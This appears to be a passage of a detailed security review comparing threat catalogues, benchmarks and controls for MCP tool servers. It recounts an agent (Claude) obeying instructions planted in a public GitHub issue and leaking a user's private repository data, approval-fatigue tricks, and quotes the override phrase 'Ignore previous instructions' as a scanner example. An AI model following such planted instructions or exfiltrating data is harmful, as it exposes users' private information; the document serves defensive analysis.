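Many articles warning about tool servers cite the claim that researchers filed 30 CVEs in 60 days. According to *MCP Security 2026*, this happened in January and February 2026, and 43% of the flaws involved command injection. The post doesn't list the 30 flaws, and the most serious one it describes, in mcp-remote, dates from July 2025. AI Agent Digest repeats both figures but puts path traversal at 13%, while *MCP Security 2026* puts it at 10%.

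The number probably comes from a blogger's running tally. *The Fourth Layer* (kai_security_ai, 2026), posted on 24 February 2026, gives the tally as 33, up from 30 three weeks earlier. The tally included 13 flaws from two unsafe ways of running code, and 13 is 43% of 30, the same share as in the later articles. However, the blogger's categories add up to 32, not 33. The blogger, Kai, claims to be an autonomous AI security researcher and sells security scans of MCP servers.

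He and colleagues date only seven of their flaws to January 2026 and none to February. Some of the difference comes from their stricter rules, which excluded records with incomplete information. Even so, the slogan is not reliable evidence of how fast flaws are appearing, and its percentages are not a reliable basis for ranking them. The two teams' counts support the same general point about command injection, and readers can check how the teams produced them.

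### How often do attacks on models succeed?

An attack benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that researchers run against several agents to compare them. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests ten agents with 405 real tools, using 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. The types include look-alike names, instructions in tool descriptions, requests for parameters that a tool doesn't need, false error messages, tool results disguised as messages from the user, and "preference manipulation", which resembles the boastful tool description.

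An agent that refuses to use any tools would be safe but useless, so MSB also has a score that combines resistance to attacks with success at the user's task.

Nearly all of these attacks belong under MCP03 or MCP06 in OWASP's beta list, so the benchmark can compare a false error message with a poisoned description, but it can't show whether either is a bigger problem than a leaked password.

*MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack on three platforms. Attacks succeeded against all four parts of the system that the researchers tested, and existing protections worked less than 30% of the time on average. These results are out of date, because AI companies have replaced the models of 2025 and many of the applications around them have changed.

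*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that the same attacks succeed 7 to 15 percentage points more often through MCP, but its own comparison doesn't clearly support this range. For InjecAgent, an older benchmark, it gives an original success rate of 24–48% and a rate of 51.2% through MCP, so the increase could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points.

Shi and colleagues instead tested whether a malicious request could make an agent trigger a known flaw in a non-malicious server. They ran 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without any defence, 56.61% of attempts succeeded. Adding warnings about the likely flaw to the tool descriptions reduced the rate to 6.69%, and also making the model reconsider each call reduced it to 0.04%.

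Surprisingly, a warning about the wrong flaw (9.89%) worked better than a general warning (21.63%). It may have made the model more likely to refuse requests of any kind, including legitimate ones.

Attacks on the same model succeeded more than half the time or almost never, depending on the software around it. A success rate therefore applies to one combination of model, host and attack, not to a whole risk category. None of these benchmarks reports results for models released in the second half of 2026, so a company that wants a figure for its current agent has to run the attacks itself, with its own defences switched on.

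### Why no single source settles the order

Each kind of evidence favours the problems that its method can detect.

| Evidence | Most common result | Nearest OWASP category | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code analysis (Kumar and colleagues) | Missing authorisation | MCP07 | How models respond to hostile text |
| Audit of live servers (*Exposed by Design*) | Weak authentication | MCP07 | Local servers |
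| CVE records (Shi and colleagues) | Command injection | MCP05 | Flaws that nobody looked for or reported |
| Attack benchmarks (MSB) | None, since researchers choose the attacks | MCP03, MCP06 | How often real attackers try them |

Leaked secrets (MCP01) don't come first in any of these sources. *Exposed by Design* reports exposed tokens on 18 of the 414 servers in the live audit, command injection on 38 and tool poisoning on 47. But the tool-poisoning tests include checks for tool definitions that change without notice, so the 47 servers aren't necessarily malicious.

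Three other OWASP categories hardly appear in the data, but their low counts don't show how large the risk is. A scanner that reads a server's code can't detect whether a company widened the server's permissions over time (MCP02) or whether anyone approved the server (MCP09). The 51 types of weakness in the Python study also don't include insufficient logging (MCP08), although the NSA found many implementations that keep no logs.

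Incident reports come closest to showing real harm, but they cover only what somebody noticed. The `postmark-mcp` theft left investigators an extra recipient to find in email logs. An attacker who quietly queries an open server may leave much less evidence, since a malicious call to such a server looks almost the same as a legitimate one, according to Wiz. Organisations with poor logs will also report fewer incidents of every kind, so a ranking based on incidents would make them look the safest.

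## Where do the catalogues overlap, disagree and leave gaps?

Incident counts also depend on how people classify each incident. This table extends the earlier comparison of the three main catalogues to all ten of OWASP's categories and adds four risks that OWASP's beta has no category for. The matches are again approximate.

| Risk | OWASP beta | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA concern |
|---|---|---|---|
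| Leaked secrets | MCP01 | MCP-T1, MCP-T5 | Token and session security |
| Growing permissions | MCP02 | MCP-T2 | Access control, approval workflows |
| Tool poisoning | MCP03 | MCP-T4, MCP-T6 | Approval workflows, if a tool changes after approval |
| Tampered software | MCP04 | MCP-T6, MCP-T8, MCP-T11 | None |
| Command injection | MCP05 | MCP-T3, MCP-T4 | Insecure serialisation |
| Prompt injection | MCP06 | MCP-T4 | Insecure serialisation |
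| Weak checks on callers | MCP07 | MCP-T1, MCP-T2, MCP-T7, MCP-T8 | Access control, token and session security |
| Missing records | MCP08 | MCP-T12 | Audit logs |
| Shadow servers | MCP09 | MCP-T6, MCP-T8, MCP-T11 | None |
| Over-sharing | MCP10 | MCP-T2, MCP-T8 | Access control, misconfiguration |
| Exhausted resources | None | MCP-T10 | Denial of service |
| Approval fatigue | None | MCP-T9 | None |
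| Overreliance on the model | None | MCP-T9 | None |
| Inconsistent behaviour | None | None | Inconsistent behaviour |

The catalogues agree most closely on the oldest problems, which are credentials, access checks and logs. Elsewhere, a team can't convert findings from one catalogue to another just by relabelling them. For example, MCP-T4 covers both tool poisoning and prompt injection, so a team with 12 findings under it would have to review all 12 again to see which belong under MCP03.

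*Mapping NSA's MCP guidance to the OWASP MCP Top 10*, by Gorgiev and Sutton, pairs each of the NSA's nine recommendations, rather than its eight concerns, with one OWASP category. Both work for Equixly, a company that sells security testing. Their table has no row for MCP06, MCP07 or MCP10, although they suggest tests for all ten categories. They pair the NSA's advice to search tool outputs for hidden instructions with MCP03, but it fits MCP06 at least as well. A row for MCP07 would be harder to fill because none of the nine recommendations is mainly about who may call a server, even though access control is the NSA's first concern.

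Any mapping to the beta may also need revision. In a June 2026 conference talk, Sehgal (2026), who leads the OWASP project, called the first risk on the list "Untrusted Context Injection". In late November, the project page still listed leaked secrets first and had no category with that title.

### Risks without a category in OWASP's ten

Resource exhaustion is listed in OWASP's list for LLM applications as "Unbounded Consumption", but a team that uses only the MCP list will not find it. It can do damage without causing a crash. A catalogue of documented MCP exploits (sammorrowdrums, 2026) describes a December 2025 demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The demonstration used sampling, a protocol feature that let a server request text from the client's model. A malicious server could use this to run its own jobs at the user's expense.

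Approval fatigue is a more serious omission. OWASP's beta recommends human approval for risky actions under both MCP02 and MCP06 but doesn't list fatigue, the main way that control fails. An attacker can cause the fatigue deliberately. According to sammorrowdrums, Palo Alto Networks reported in April 2025 that a malicious server could keep asking for permission until the user chose "Always Allow" to stop the interruptions. After that, the server's calls would run without review.

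In the NSA's heading "Denial of service and fatigue-based techniques", "fatigue" refers to server overload, not user fatigue. The agency's concern about approval workflows is closer to user fatigue, but it deals with missing or outdated approvals.

Overreliance on the model means that a developer builds an overly powerful tool and trusts the model to use it sensibly. For example, a tool might run any database command when the agent needs only one prepared query. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a later switch to a weaker model could make the same tool more dangerous, even if the server doesn't change.

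Only the NSA's catalogue has a heading for inconsistent behaviour. Its example is an AI travel agent that may either connect a request with an earlier email about a holiday or treat the request as new. An attacker who can influence the agent's history could use this inconsistency to steer it towards an unsafe result. The example concerns the model more than the server, which may be why the other two catalogues have no such category.

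### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker opened an issue, normally used for bug reports and suggestions, in the public repository. Anyone on GitHub can do this.
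2. The issue praised the game and complained that its author was not widely known. As a remedy, it asked for someone to read the README files (introductory notes) in all the author's repositories and add a chapter.
3. The user asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
4. Claude read the attacker's issue and followed it, fetching information from the private repositories.
5. Claude put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

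By default, Claude Desktop requires users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

In the attack through GitHub's MCP server, the agent could read the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attack needed no malicious server, poisoned tool description or programming error. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison found the same "lethal trifecta" as in the Supabase case, again supplied by one trusted server.

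The NSA instead attributes the case to broad permissions that allowed "malicious or compromised tools" to copy private content into public repositories. The permissions were too broad, but the tools were neither malicious nor compromised. An organisation that followed the NSA's account might inspect the server, find nothing wrong and remain exposed to the next hostile issue.

### Causes, attack steps and consequences

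Each part of the incident fits a different category.

| Part of the incident | Type | OWASP beta | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach every repository | Cause | MCP02, loosely | Excessive permissions (MCP-T2) | Access control |
| The model does not separate data from instructions | Cause | MCP06 | Prompt injection (MCP-T4) | Insecure serialisation, loosely |
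| A user has chosen "Always Allow" | Possible cause | None | Approval fatigue (MCP-T9) | Approval workflows, loosely |
| The attacker plants text in an issue | Attack step | MCP06, arguably MCP03 | Resource content poisoning (MCP-T4) | Insecure serialisation |
| Private data becomes public | Consequence | MCP10, loosely | Data exfiltration (MCP-T5) | None |

MCP02 is a loose match because the access was broad from the start. MCP10 is also a loose match because the attacker asked for the private data, so it wasn't carried over from one task to another by accident.

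If a team can choose only one label, the best fit is MCP06 in OWASP's list and MCP-T4 in the coalition's, because both identify the hostile text. The NSA's account of the case points to access control instead. Two competent teams could therefore investigate the same leak and report different main causes.

OWASP's ten categories mix causes, attack steps and consequences. Missing records (MCP08) are a condition that exists before any attack, prompt injection (MCP06) is something an attacker does, and over-sharing (MCP10) is mostly a consequence. MCP01's title combines a cause, "Token Mismanagement", with its consequence, "Secret Exposure".

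The coalition's twelve categories are more consistent, since all their titles describe a control that is missing or has failed, with words such as "improper", "insufficient" or "absence". Attack steps and consequences appear one level down, among the individual threats. Organizing the categories by control helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it is less convenient for someone who knows only that private data has become public.

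An incident log can use separate fields, as sammorrowdrums does, for what happened, which MCP feature made it possible and whether anyone can prevent it. For the GitHub case, the second field identifies a single connection that gave the agent access to both strangers' text and private repositories. This is more useful to an investigator than the label "MCP06" alone because it describes the combination that has to change.

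### Fixes that address different categories

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, and it offers a product that enforces such rules. Software between the agent and the server compares the repository in each call with the one in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, Claude could still have read the hostile issue but could not then have accessed the private repositories. The rule would also block some legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. A token limited to the Pacman repository would also have kept the private data out of reach.

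The company argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing the server. GitHub has since made three changes that deal with parts of it:

- In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced scanning of tool calls that involve public repositories, to stop passwords and keys from leaking. This would not have recognised a salary or a plan to move abroad as a secret.
- In December, an update from GitHub (2025) introduced automatic removal of invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests. The instructions in the demonstration were in ordinary visible English, so they would have remained.
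- The same update added an optional lockdown mode for public repositories. The server then refuses to return an issue if its author lacks permission to change the code. This would have stopped the agent from opening the attacker's issue.

Lockdown mode has an obvious drawback for open-source projects, where strangers write many of the useful bug reports. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* also describes a flaw that could let hostile content through lockdown mode. A server shared by several users stored the first user's access details and applied them to everyone else.

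A report could list all three changes as work on MCP06, but only lockdown mode addresses this attack. So a team checking whether it is protected has to consider the route the text takes as well as the category.

### MCP-38, an attempt at full coverage

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, argue that a general heading such as "prompt injection" is too coarse when different attacks need different countermeasures. Their taxonomy, published in March 2026, has 38 threats. They derived it in four phases:

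1. They divided MCP into four surfaces (the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the protocol and the server) and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each one.
2. They compared the resulting threats with OWASP's LLM and agentic lists and MITRE ATT&CK, then with a benchmark and earlier research. A threat got its own number if these sources described it only partly or not at all. The researchers merged threats with the same root cause and attack surface, and split those that needed different remedies.
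3. They kept a threat only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. The evidence came from CVE records, security advisories, published demonstrations and reports about server registries.
4. They sorted the 38 survivors into five groups by the type of remedy required.

| Group | Threats | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | 6 | Poisoned tool descriptions | Check and clean tool definitions |
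| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | 6 | Hidden instructions in retrieved data | Isolate context in the host |
| Identity, trust and supply chain | 12 | Rug pulls | Cryptographic checks and secure coding |
| Access control and logic drift | 8 | Approval fatigue | Enforced policies and limits at run time |
| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | 6 | Denial of wallet | Monitor data flows and set quotas |

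Sorting threats by remedy helps a team decide what to build, but several threats are in the wrong group. Command injection is in the second group, yet isolating the model's context does not stop a server from pasting a file name into a command. Sandbox escape is in the third, although a signed server from a known publisher can still have a weak sandbox.

The evidence is also weaker than the third phase suggests. For approval fatigue, the table of definitions cites only OWASP's agentic list, which is another catalogue, not a record of an attack. The GitHub case was a demonstration by researchers in May, using an issue and an account created for the test. Shen and colleagues describe it as "confirmed in production" and say that attackers planted malicious files in early 2025.

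Shen and colleagues map their threats to OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, and every category in both lists has at least one match. Prompt injection on the LLM list, for instance, matches five MCP-38 threats, including separate entries for instructions from users and instructions in retrieved data. The researchers separate these two because they require different detection methods.

The paper also says that three threats have no OWASP equivalent: preference manipulation (wording that biases the model's choice of tool), rug pulls and DNS rebinding. But its own table matches all three with supply-chain risks on both OWASP lists, and it matches each of the 38 threats with at least one entry on each list. Some matches may be too loose, since the table also pairs weak separation between customers with an entry about vector databases. Either way, the table does not show that the three threats are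 new.

The comparison leaves out the two catalogues closest to MCP-38, the OWASP MCP Top 10 and the coalition's paper, so it doesn't show what MCP-38 adds to either. The coalition's paper was published two months before MCP-38, and more than twenty of its threat names nearly match names in MCP-38, including "Full Schema Poisoning" and "Invisible Agent Activity".

Shen and colleagues cite Adversa AI's *MCP Security* (2025), a vendor's ranked list of 25 vulnerabilities. Several of its category names closely match the coalition's, possibly because Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI helps lead the group that wrote the coalition's paper. As with the NSA and the coalition, agreement between these lists is therefore not independent confirmation.

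### How many threats do the security tools cover?

Shen and colleagues checked five security tools against their taxonomy. They report that the tools together cover "at most 18 of 38 categories", but their table gives a lower figure.

| Tool | MCP-38 threats covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI MCP Scanner | 07, 08, 10, 33 | 4 |
| MCP-Scan | 10, 13, 16, 25 | 4 |
| Akto MCP Proxy | 07, 08, 24, 25 | 4 |
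| Promptfoo MCP Proxy | 04, 24, 25 | 3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 07, 37 | 2 |
| All five, without repeats | 04, 07, 08, 10, 13, 16, 24, 25, 33, 37 | 10 |

The table has 17 entries, including repeats. Without the repeats, the tools cover 10 of the 38 threats (26%) and leave 28 uncovered. "At most 18" is literally true, but it makes the tools look almost twice as comprehensive as the table does.

None of the five tools covers threat 20, hidden instructions in retrieved data, which began the GitHub attack. Two cover threat 24, the leak that ended it. According to the table, MCP-Scan covers neither, although its maker, Invariant Labs, recommended it for monitoring this kind of attack. The disagreement is hard to settle because the table gives no detection rates, so a tool that catches one crude example of a threat would get the same credit as one that catches nearly every example.

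### Short lists and long lists

A short list is easier to use. A developer can keep ten risks in mind while reviewing a server, and a manager can discuss all ten in one meeting. Checking 20 servers takes 200 judgements with OWASP's ten categories and 760 with MCP-38, so a team that would not finish the longer review is better off with the shorter list.

One category may cover risks with different remedies. OWASP's page on MCP06 recommends seven kinds of control, from cleaning metadata to limiting the agent's access. One of them, a filter for phrases like "ignore previous", would have missed the friendly request in the GitHub issue, whereas limiting access would have protected the private repositories. A team that installed only the filter could truthfully report having a control for MCP06 and still be exposed to this kind of attack.

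Tool poisoning (MCP03) has the same problem. MCP-38 has separate entries for poisoned descriptions, poisoned schemas and rug pulls. A reviewer can look for the first two before approving a server if they also read the text inside the schema. That review can't detect a rug pull, because the operator changes the tool after approval. To detect such changes, Gorgiev and Sutton suggest storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each tool description at approval and comparing it at every new connection.

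Long catalogues can still have gaps. Adversa AI defines a category for missing resource limits, but none of its 25 vulnerabilities belongs to it. Detailed catalogues can also leave classification in dispute. Shen and colleagues complain that no existing framework describes the GitHub case with a single entry, yet they use it as evidence for three MCP-38 threats.

A longer catalogue can make severity less clear, because the same attack can seem more or less urgent depending on which entry it is filed under. On Adversa AI's list, the GitHub case fits "Prompt Injection", which is ranked first, with critical impact and "trivial" to exploit. It also fits "Cross-Repository Data Theft", which is ranked twentieth, with medium impact and "complex" to exploit.

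A list with two levels avoids most of this trade-off. The coalition already has one, with categories for discussion and numbered threats for detailed work. OWASP could keep its ten headings and add a few numbered entries under the broadest ones. It could sensibly follow the rule Shen and colleagues used, which splits threats when they need different checks. Under that rule, poisoned descriptions and rug pulls get separate entries, but two phrasings of the same hidden instruction share one.

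## How does an organisation use a catalogue to decide which controls come first?

One category can need several controls, and one control can reduce several risks, so an organisation can't simply buy one product for each entry in a catalogue. It also can't score an entry until it knows what its own servers can reach. The work therefore starts with the servers, and the catalogue comes in later as a checklist. The following procedure combines advice from the Coalition for Secure AI and the NSA with the scoring methods described earlier:

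1. List every server, including those nobody approved.
2. Record each server's publisher, version, location and owner, the data it can reach and the actions it can take.
3. Go through the catalogue and mark the categories that apply to each server. For each one, write a sentence on how the harm would happen.
4. Score these findings, using the same method for all of them.
5. Match each finding to the controls that would prevent it or limit the damage.
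6. Put the controls in order by how much risk they remove, what they cost and what has to happen before them.
7. Test the controls, and repeat the procedure when something changes.

The list of servers has to come first because nobody can patch or log a server they don't know about.

### Finding the servers and recording their powers

The coalition wants an inventory to record each server's version, owner and purpose, and the NSA adds patch history and known security problems. Network scans miss many local servers, and the settings files that list them are hard to find. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that the most common file name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the code repositories that keep such settings in a file, so a search for that name alone would miss most of them.

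Connections to remote servers are visible in network traffic. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes a feature from the network company Cloudflare that detects when employees connect to remote servers without going through their employer's approved portal.

A server's name does not reliably show what it can do. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) advises adopters to check which operations a third-party server offers, because they may differ from those offered by the product it connects to. A server lists its advertised tools in reply to a `tools/list` request, and *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a typical host passes all of them to the model. Approving a server therefore means approving every tool it offers now and any it adds later, unless the organisation restricts them.

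The same paper notes that the protocol has no field for the sensitivity of the data a server may handle. The organisation has to record this itself. The NSA suggests grouping tools into zones, so that tools for public data such as weather forecasts stay apart from tools for health or financial records.

### Matching controls to risks

The coalition's paper has a table that pairs each of its twelve categories with controls. The table below starts from the controls instead. Its coalition column follows the paper's pairings and more detailed advice, while the matches with OWASP's beta are approximate.

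| Control | OWASP beta | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlists and review | MCP03, MCP04, MCP09 | MCP-T11 | Choose supported projects |
| Pinning, signatures and patches | MCP03, MCP04, MCP05 | MCP-T6, MCP-T11 | Sign messages; track and patch flaws |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | MCP01, MCP02, MCP07 | MCP-T1, MCP-T2, MCP-T5 | Design for boundaries |
| Sandboxing | MCP04, MCP05 | MCP-T3, MCP-T5, MCP-T8 | Constrain and sandbox tools |
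| Input and output checks | MCP03, MCP05, MCP06, MCP10 | MCP-T3, MCP-T4, MCP-T5 | Validate parameters; filter outputs |
| Human approval | MCP02, MCP06 | MCP-T2, MCP-T9 | None |
| Logs and gateways | MCP08, MCP09 | MCP-T12 | Log every call |
| Network scans | MCP07, MCP09 | MCP-T11 | Scan for open or vulnerable servers |
| Encryption and network rules | MCP07 | MCP-T7, MCP-T8, MCP-T10 | Design for boundaries |

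The last row has a gap. For MCP-T10, which includes attacks that run up large bills, the coalition's table lists only network and transport security. Those controls include limits on message size, but a thousand small, properly encrypted calls can still be expensive. An organisation that pays for each call also needs a spending limit or a quota.

### Allowlists, pinned versions and signatures

An allowlist works only if something enforces it. The coalition suggests using device-management software, which controls the settings on employees' machines. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), also calls for company allowlists and registries. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes private registries or gateways, together with sandboxes for any code that nobody has vetted. None of these measures would have stopped the attack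 through GitHub's server, which would have passed most reviews because it was official and was not malicious.

Pinning keeps an approved server at the version the reviewers read. The coalition recommends pinning to a hash rather than a version range, because a range lets in new releases. But a hash covers only the code in the package. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads part of its code from an outside address each time it starts. An attacker who takes over that address can change the server's behaviour without changing the package's hash.

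Pinning also preserves old flaws. He and colleagues advise users of `mcp-server-git` to install version 2025.12.17 or later, and users of the protocol's TypeScript software development kit to install 1.25.1 or later. A company that had pinned earlier versions and stopped reading security notices would still have the flaws fixed in those releases. Someone therefore has to watch for fixes, review them and update the pinned version.

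A signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the package since it was signed, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious package. For example, the developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the version that stole emails.

Users can't pin a remote server's code. The coalition recommends, as one alternative, running the server in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't easily tamper with. The environment can use remote attestation to prove to the client which code it is running. This requires the operator's cooperation, and the coalition warns that it doesn't address vulnerabilities in the code.

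### Tokens and sandboxes

The coalition recommends removing write permission from tokens when an agent only needs to read, and limiting tokens to particular resources where possible. It also recommends making tokens expire quickly and work only for a client that holds a matching secret key. These last two measures limit the use of stolen tokens, but they don't help when hostile text misleads the agent, because the agent has a valid token and the right key. Only narrower permissions reduce the damage in that case.

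The coalition says that servers which open files, run commands or make network connections should always run in a sandbox. Many developers use containers, but the coalition warns that these "should not be relied upon as a strong security boundary". Containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. The coalition suggests adding stronger isolation, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to listed addresses.

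A server in a sandbox still needs access to the data and systems it works with. If a database server can delete customer records, even a perfect sandbox will protect the laptop it runs on but not the records.

### Checks, approvals and logs

Input checks are most reliable when the rule is exact, such as "this field must contain a date". Output checks are weaker because they have to detect hostile meaning in ordinary language. The NSA recommends scanning outputs for forbidden keywords and hidden instructions, and treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next tool. The GitHub demonstration showed that such a filter can't replace narrow permissions.

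*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found that 62.8% of the applications it examined required no human approval before running a tool. Where approval prompts exist, users can often switch them off. The coalition suggests either locking the host's settings so that employees can't disable the prompts, or having the server ask the user to confirm. Only the first remedy is suitable for a third-party server, because a malicious server could skip the confirmation.

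More prompts can make matters worse by causing approval fatigue. The *OWASP MCP Security Guide* from Bastion, a company that sells compliance services, suggests three levels of approval. Reading harmless data needs no approval. For ordinary changes, the user sees what will happen and can cancel. Deleting data, sending messages outside the company and opening sensitive records require explicit approval. This sensibly saves the user's attention for the few calls that deserve it, provided the dialog box shows the whole call, which it did not in the WhatsApp attack.

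The NSA recommends that logs include exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results, and that organisations feed these logs into their existing monitoring systems. A gateway can produce such logs for many servers and, as Obot explains, can use the tool names in the new HTTP headers to allow or block calls. But the NSA describes security proxies that understand MCP as still maturing and advises caution with sensitive data. Calls to local servers over the standard streams also bypass a network gateway.

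### Approving an outside server

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *CheatSheet* (November 2025) is a guide for organisations that use servers they didn't write. It covers authentication, authorisation, client sandboxing, safe server discovery and the workflow for governing servers, and it stresses minimal privileges and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, summarises the guide in three principles: understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and monitor it continuously.

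The coalition's advice supplies details for each principle. Together they give an approval procedure like this:

1. An employee asks for the server, states its purpose and becomes its owner.
2. A reviewer identifies the publisher and checks whether the service's own provider offers a server, which the coalition prefers.
3. The reviewer verifies the package's signature or hash, scans its code and dependencies, and lists its privileges.
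4. The security team sets the limits: the permissions, the sandbox and the other servers that may share the agent.
5. The team adds that exact version to the allowlist and records the review.
6. A small group tries the server while the team watches the logs. The team keeps a way to return to the previous version.
7. The team reviews the server again at regular intervals and after any change. When nobody needs it, they remove it and cancel its credentials.

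The third step should extend to the company that builds or hosts the server. SC Media describes a flaw at Smithery, a hosting platform, that exposed a token with control over more than 3,000 hosted servers. Reading one server's code would not have revealed the flaw. SC Media presents this as a case in which attackers gained access, but it describes only what they could have done "if exploited".

SC Media also suggests that restricting network destinations or monitoring traffic could have exposed a package that stole emails, evidently `postmark-mcp`. That is doubtful, because the package sent the copied emails through Postmark, the email service it was built to use.

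### The developer guide and the Agent Control Standard

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026) appeared in February and addresses the people who build servers. Bastion's summary gives its recommendations in eight areas and a minimum bar of five points:

- strong identity checks, with central enforcement of policy
- strict separation between sessions, and limits on resources
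- signed tools with pinned versions, formal approval and accurate descriptions
- checks on the structure of every message
- hardened deployment, with secrets in a vault and thorough logs

An organisation that buys a server can turn these points into questions for the supplier. A supplier that can't explain how it keeps customers' sessions separate is a poor choice for confidential data, however well it does on the other four points.

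Some answers will have to be "no". The guide asks for signed tool definitions, but Bastion notes that MCP has no built-in way to sign them. The guide also says never to keep secrets in environment variables, but the protocol tells local servers to take credentials from the environment. Bastion recommends injecting secrets from a vault or asking the user for them at run time, which at least keeps them out of settings files.

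The user's organisation can carry out other recommendations itself. It can start a new session for each task, so that hostile text from one task can't affect the next. It can also have a second model, with a separate context, judge whether each proposed tool call complies with the organisation's policy. The second model may also make mistakes, but an attacker has to get past both models.

Bastion criticises the guide for offering no way to set priorities, which matters to anyone who hopes to use its eight areas as a work plan. Bastion also criticises it for giving little advice on third-party servers, but this is less serious because OWASP had already covered that subject in November.

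OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* covers enforcement while an agent is running. It defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform lets outside software inspect or control what the agent is doing. A company could use a hook to block any email to an outside address after the agent has opened a customer's record. ACS policies are meant to be portable, so the company would not have to rewrite this rule for every agent platform it uses.

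BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* lists three layers in the Agent Control Standard (ACS): Instrument for enforcing policies, Trace for following an agent's actions, and Inspect for keeping an inventory of agents. According to Business Wire, the standard is free, open source and intended to be vendor-neutral, though its coordinators include staff of the security company Zenity. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September 2026 that ACS had joined it. ACS helps only where an agent platform provides the hooks it needs, so a buyer should ask about them before relying on it.

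### Two mappings by Microsoft

Microsoft has published two documents that match its products to OWASP's beta. In the first, a self-assessment of its agent-governance toolkit, Microsoft rates three risks as only partly covered: leaked secrets (MCP01), prompt injection (MCP06) and shadow servers (MCP09).

Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* mapping has a second table that rates the toolkit's packages for five programming languages. In that table, supply-chain attacks (MCP04) and command injection (MCP05) have only partial coverage in every language, although the summary lists both as "Covered". Microsoft explains that the summary also counts proxies and services outside the packages. A team that installs only the Python package therefore gets less coverage than the summary suggests.

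A risk rated "Covered" may also be only partly addressed. For MCP05, the toolkit's gateway blocks suspicious characters and patterns in the parameters of tool calls. This check would not have stopped the mcp-remote flaw, which let a server run a command during login, before any tool call. For MCP06, the toolkit uses a pattern-matching scanner, which Microsoft admits attackers can bypass by encoding, splitting or rewording their instructions. The same scanner looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions under MCP03, which Microsoft rates as covered.

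The second mapping, Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10 Security Guidance for Azure*, matches each risk to services in the company's cloud. For shadow servers, its *MCP09* page recommends rules that block any new deployment that lacks labels for approval, owner and review date. It also recommends rules that deny public internet access by default, and regular searches for servers that nobody owns.

These rules could have prevented the forgotten conference demo, because Azure would have refused either the deployment or its public address. They can't detect a local server on an employee's laptop. An approval label shows only that someone entered it, so if developers can add the label themselves, they can deploy a server without a review.

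When a supplier claims coverage, an organisation should therefore ask which attacks the supplier tried, on which parts of the system, and how many got through. Microsoft's self-assessment gives short code examples, such as a description beginning "Ignore previous instructions", but no success rates.

### Where the defences sit

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a system should stop each attack. It sorts 49 attacks into six layers and gives each attack a primary and a secondary defence. The primary defence is the earliest point at which someone can prevent the attack, and the secondary one contains the damage if that fails. In a rug pull, the registry or approval stage is the primary defence. But the server behaves well at that stage, so the host also has to watch for later changes.

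The researchers then judged which of the 49 attacks each of 13 defence tools could address.

| Layer | Highest coverage by one tool | Tools with no coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 5 of 13 |
| Host | 38% | 3 of 13 |
| Client | 36% | 5 of 13 |
| Server | 50% | 3 of 13 |
| Network connection | 50% | 10 of 13 |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 4 of 13 |

A tool counts as covering an attack if its design could reasonably detect, block or limit the attack, whether or not anyone has tested this, so these percentages are not detection rates.

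Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the host, the network connection and the supply chain lack defences. The evidence is clearest for the network connection. They write that only one tool covers it, although their table gives two others 25% each. Even counting those two, ten tools don't cover it. However, they consider only defences made for MCP. Ordinary encryption protects against someone who intercepts messages, so a 0% for the network connection doesn't mean that a company has no protection.

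The 100% result for the supply chain is harder to interpret. It belongs to ToolHive, a program for deploying servers, but the paper's attack-by-attack table doesn't list ToolHive as covering tool poisoning, one of the six attacks in that layer. The figure alone is therefore not a good reason to choose ToolHive.

The researchers recommend that practitioners use stronger policy checks, narrower permissions and better records in the host. This suits organisations that use third-party servers, because they can often configure the host but can't rewrite the server. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the server developer's perspective. It finds that controls inside a server can address about half of OWASP's ten categories with medium or high confidence. Two more need a gateway, and the remaining three involve the mixing of instructions and data, which a server's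 developer can't fix.

### Four servers and the first five actions

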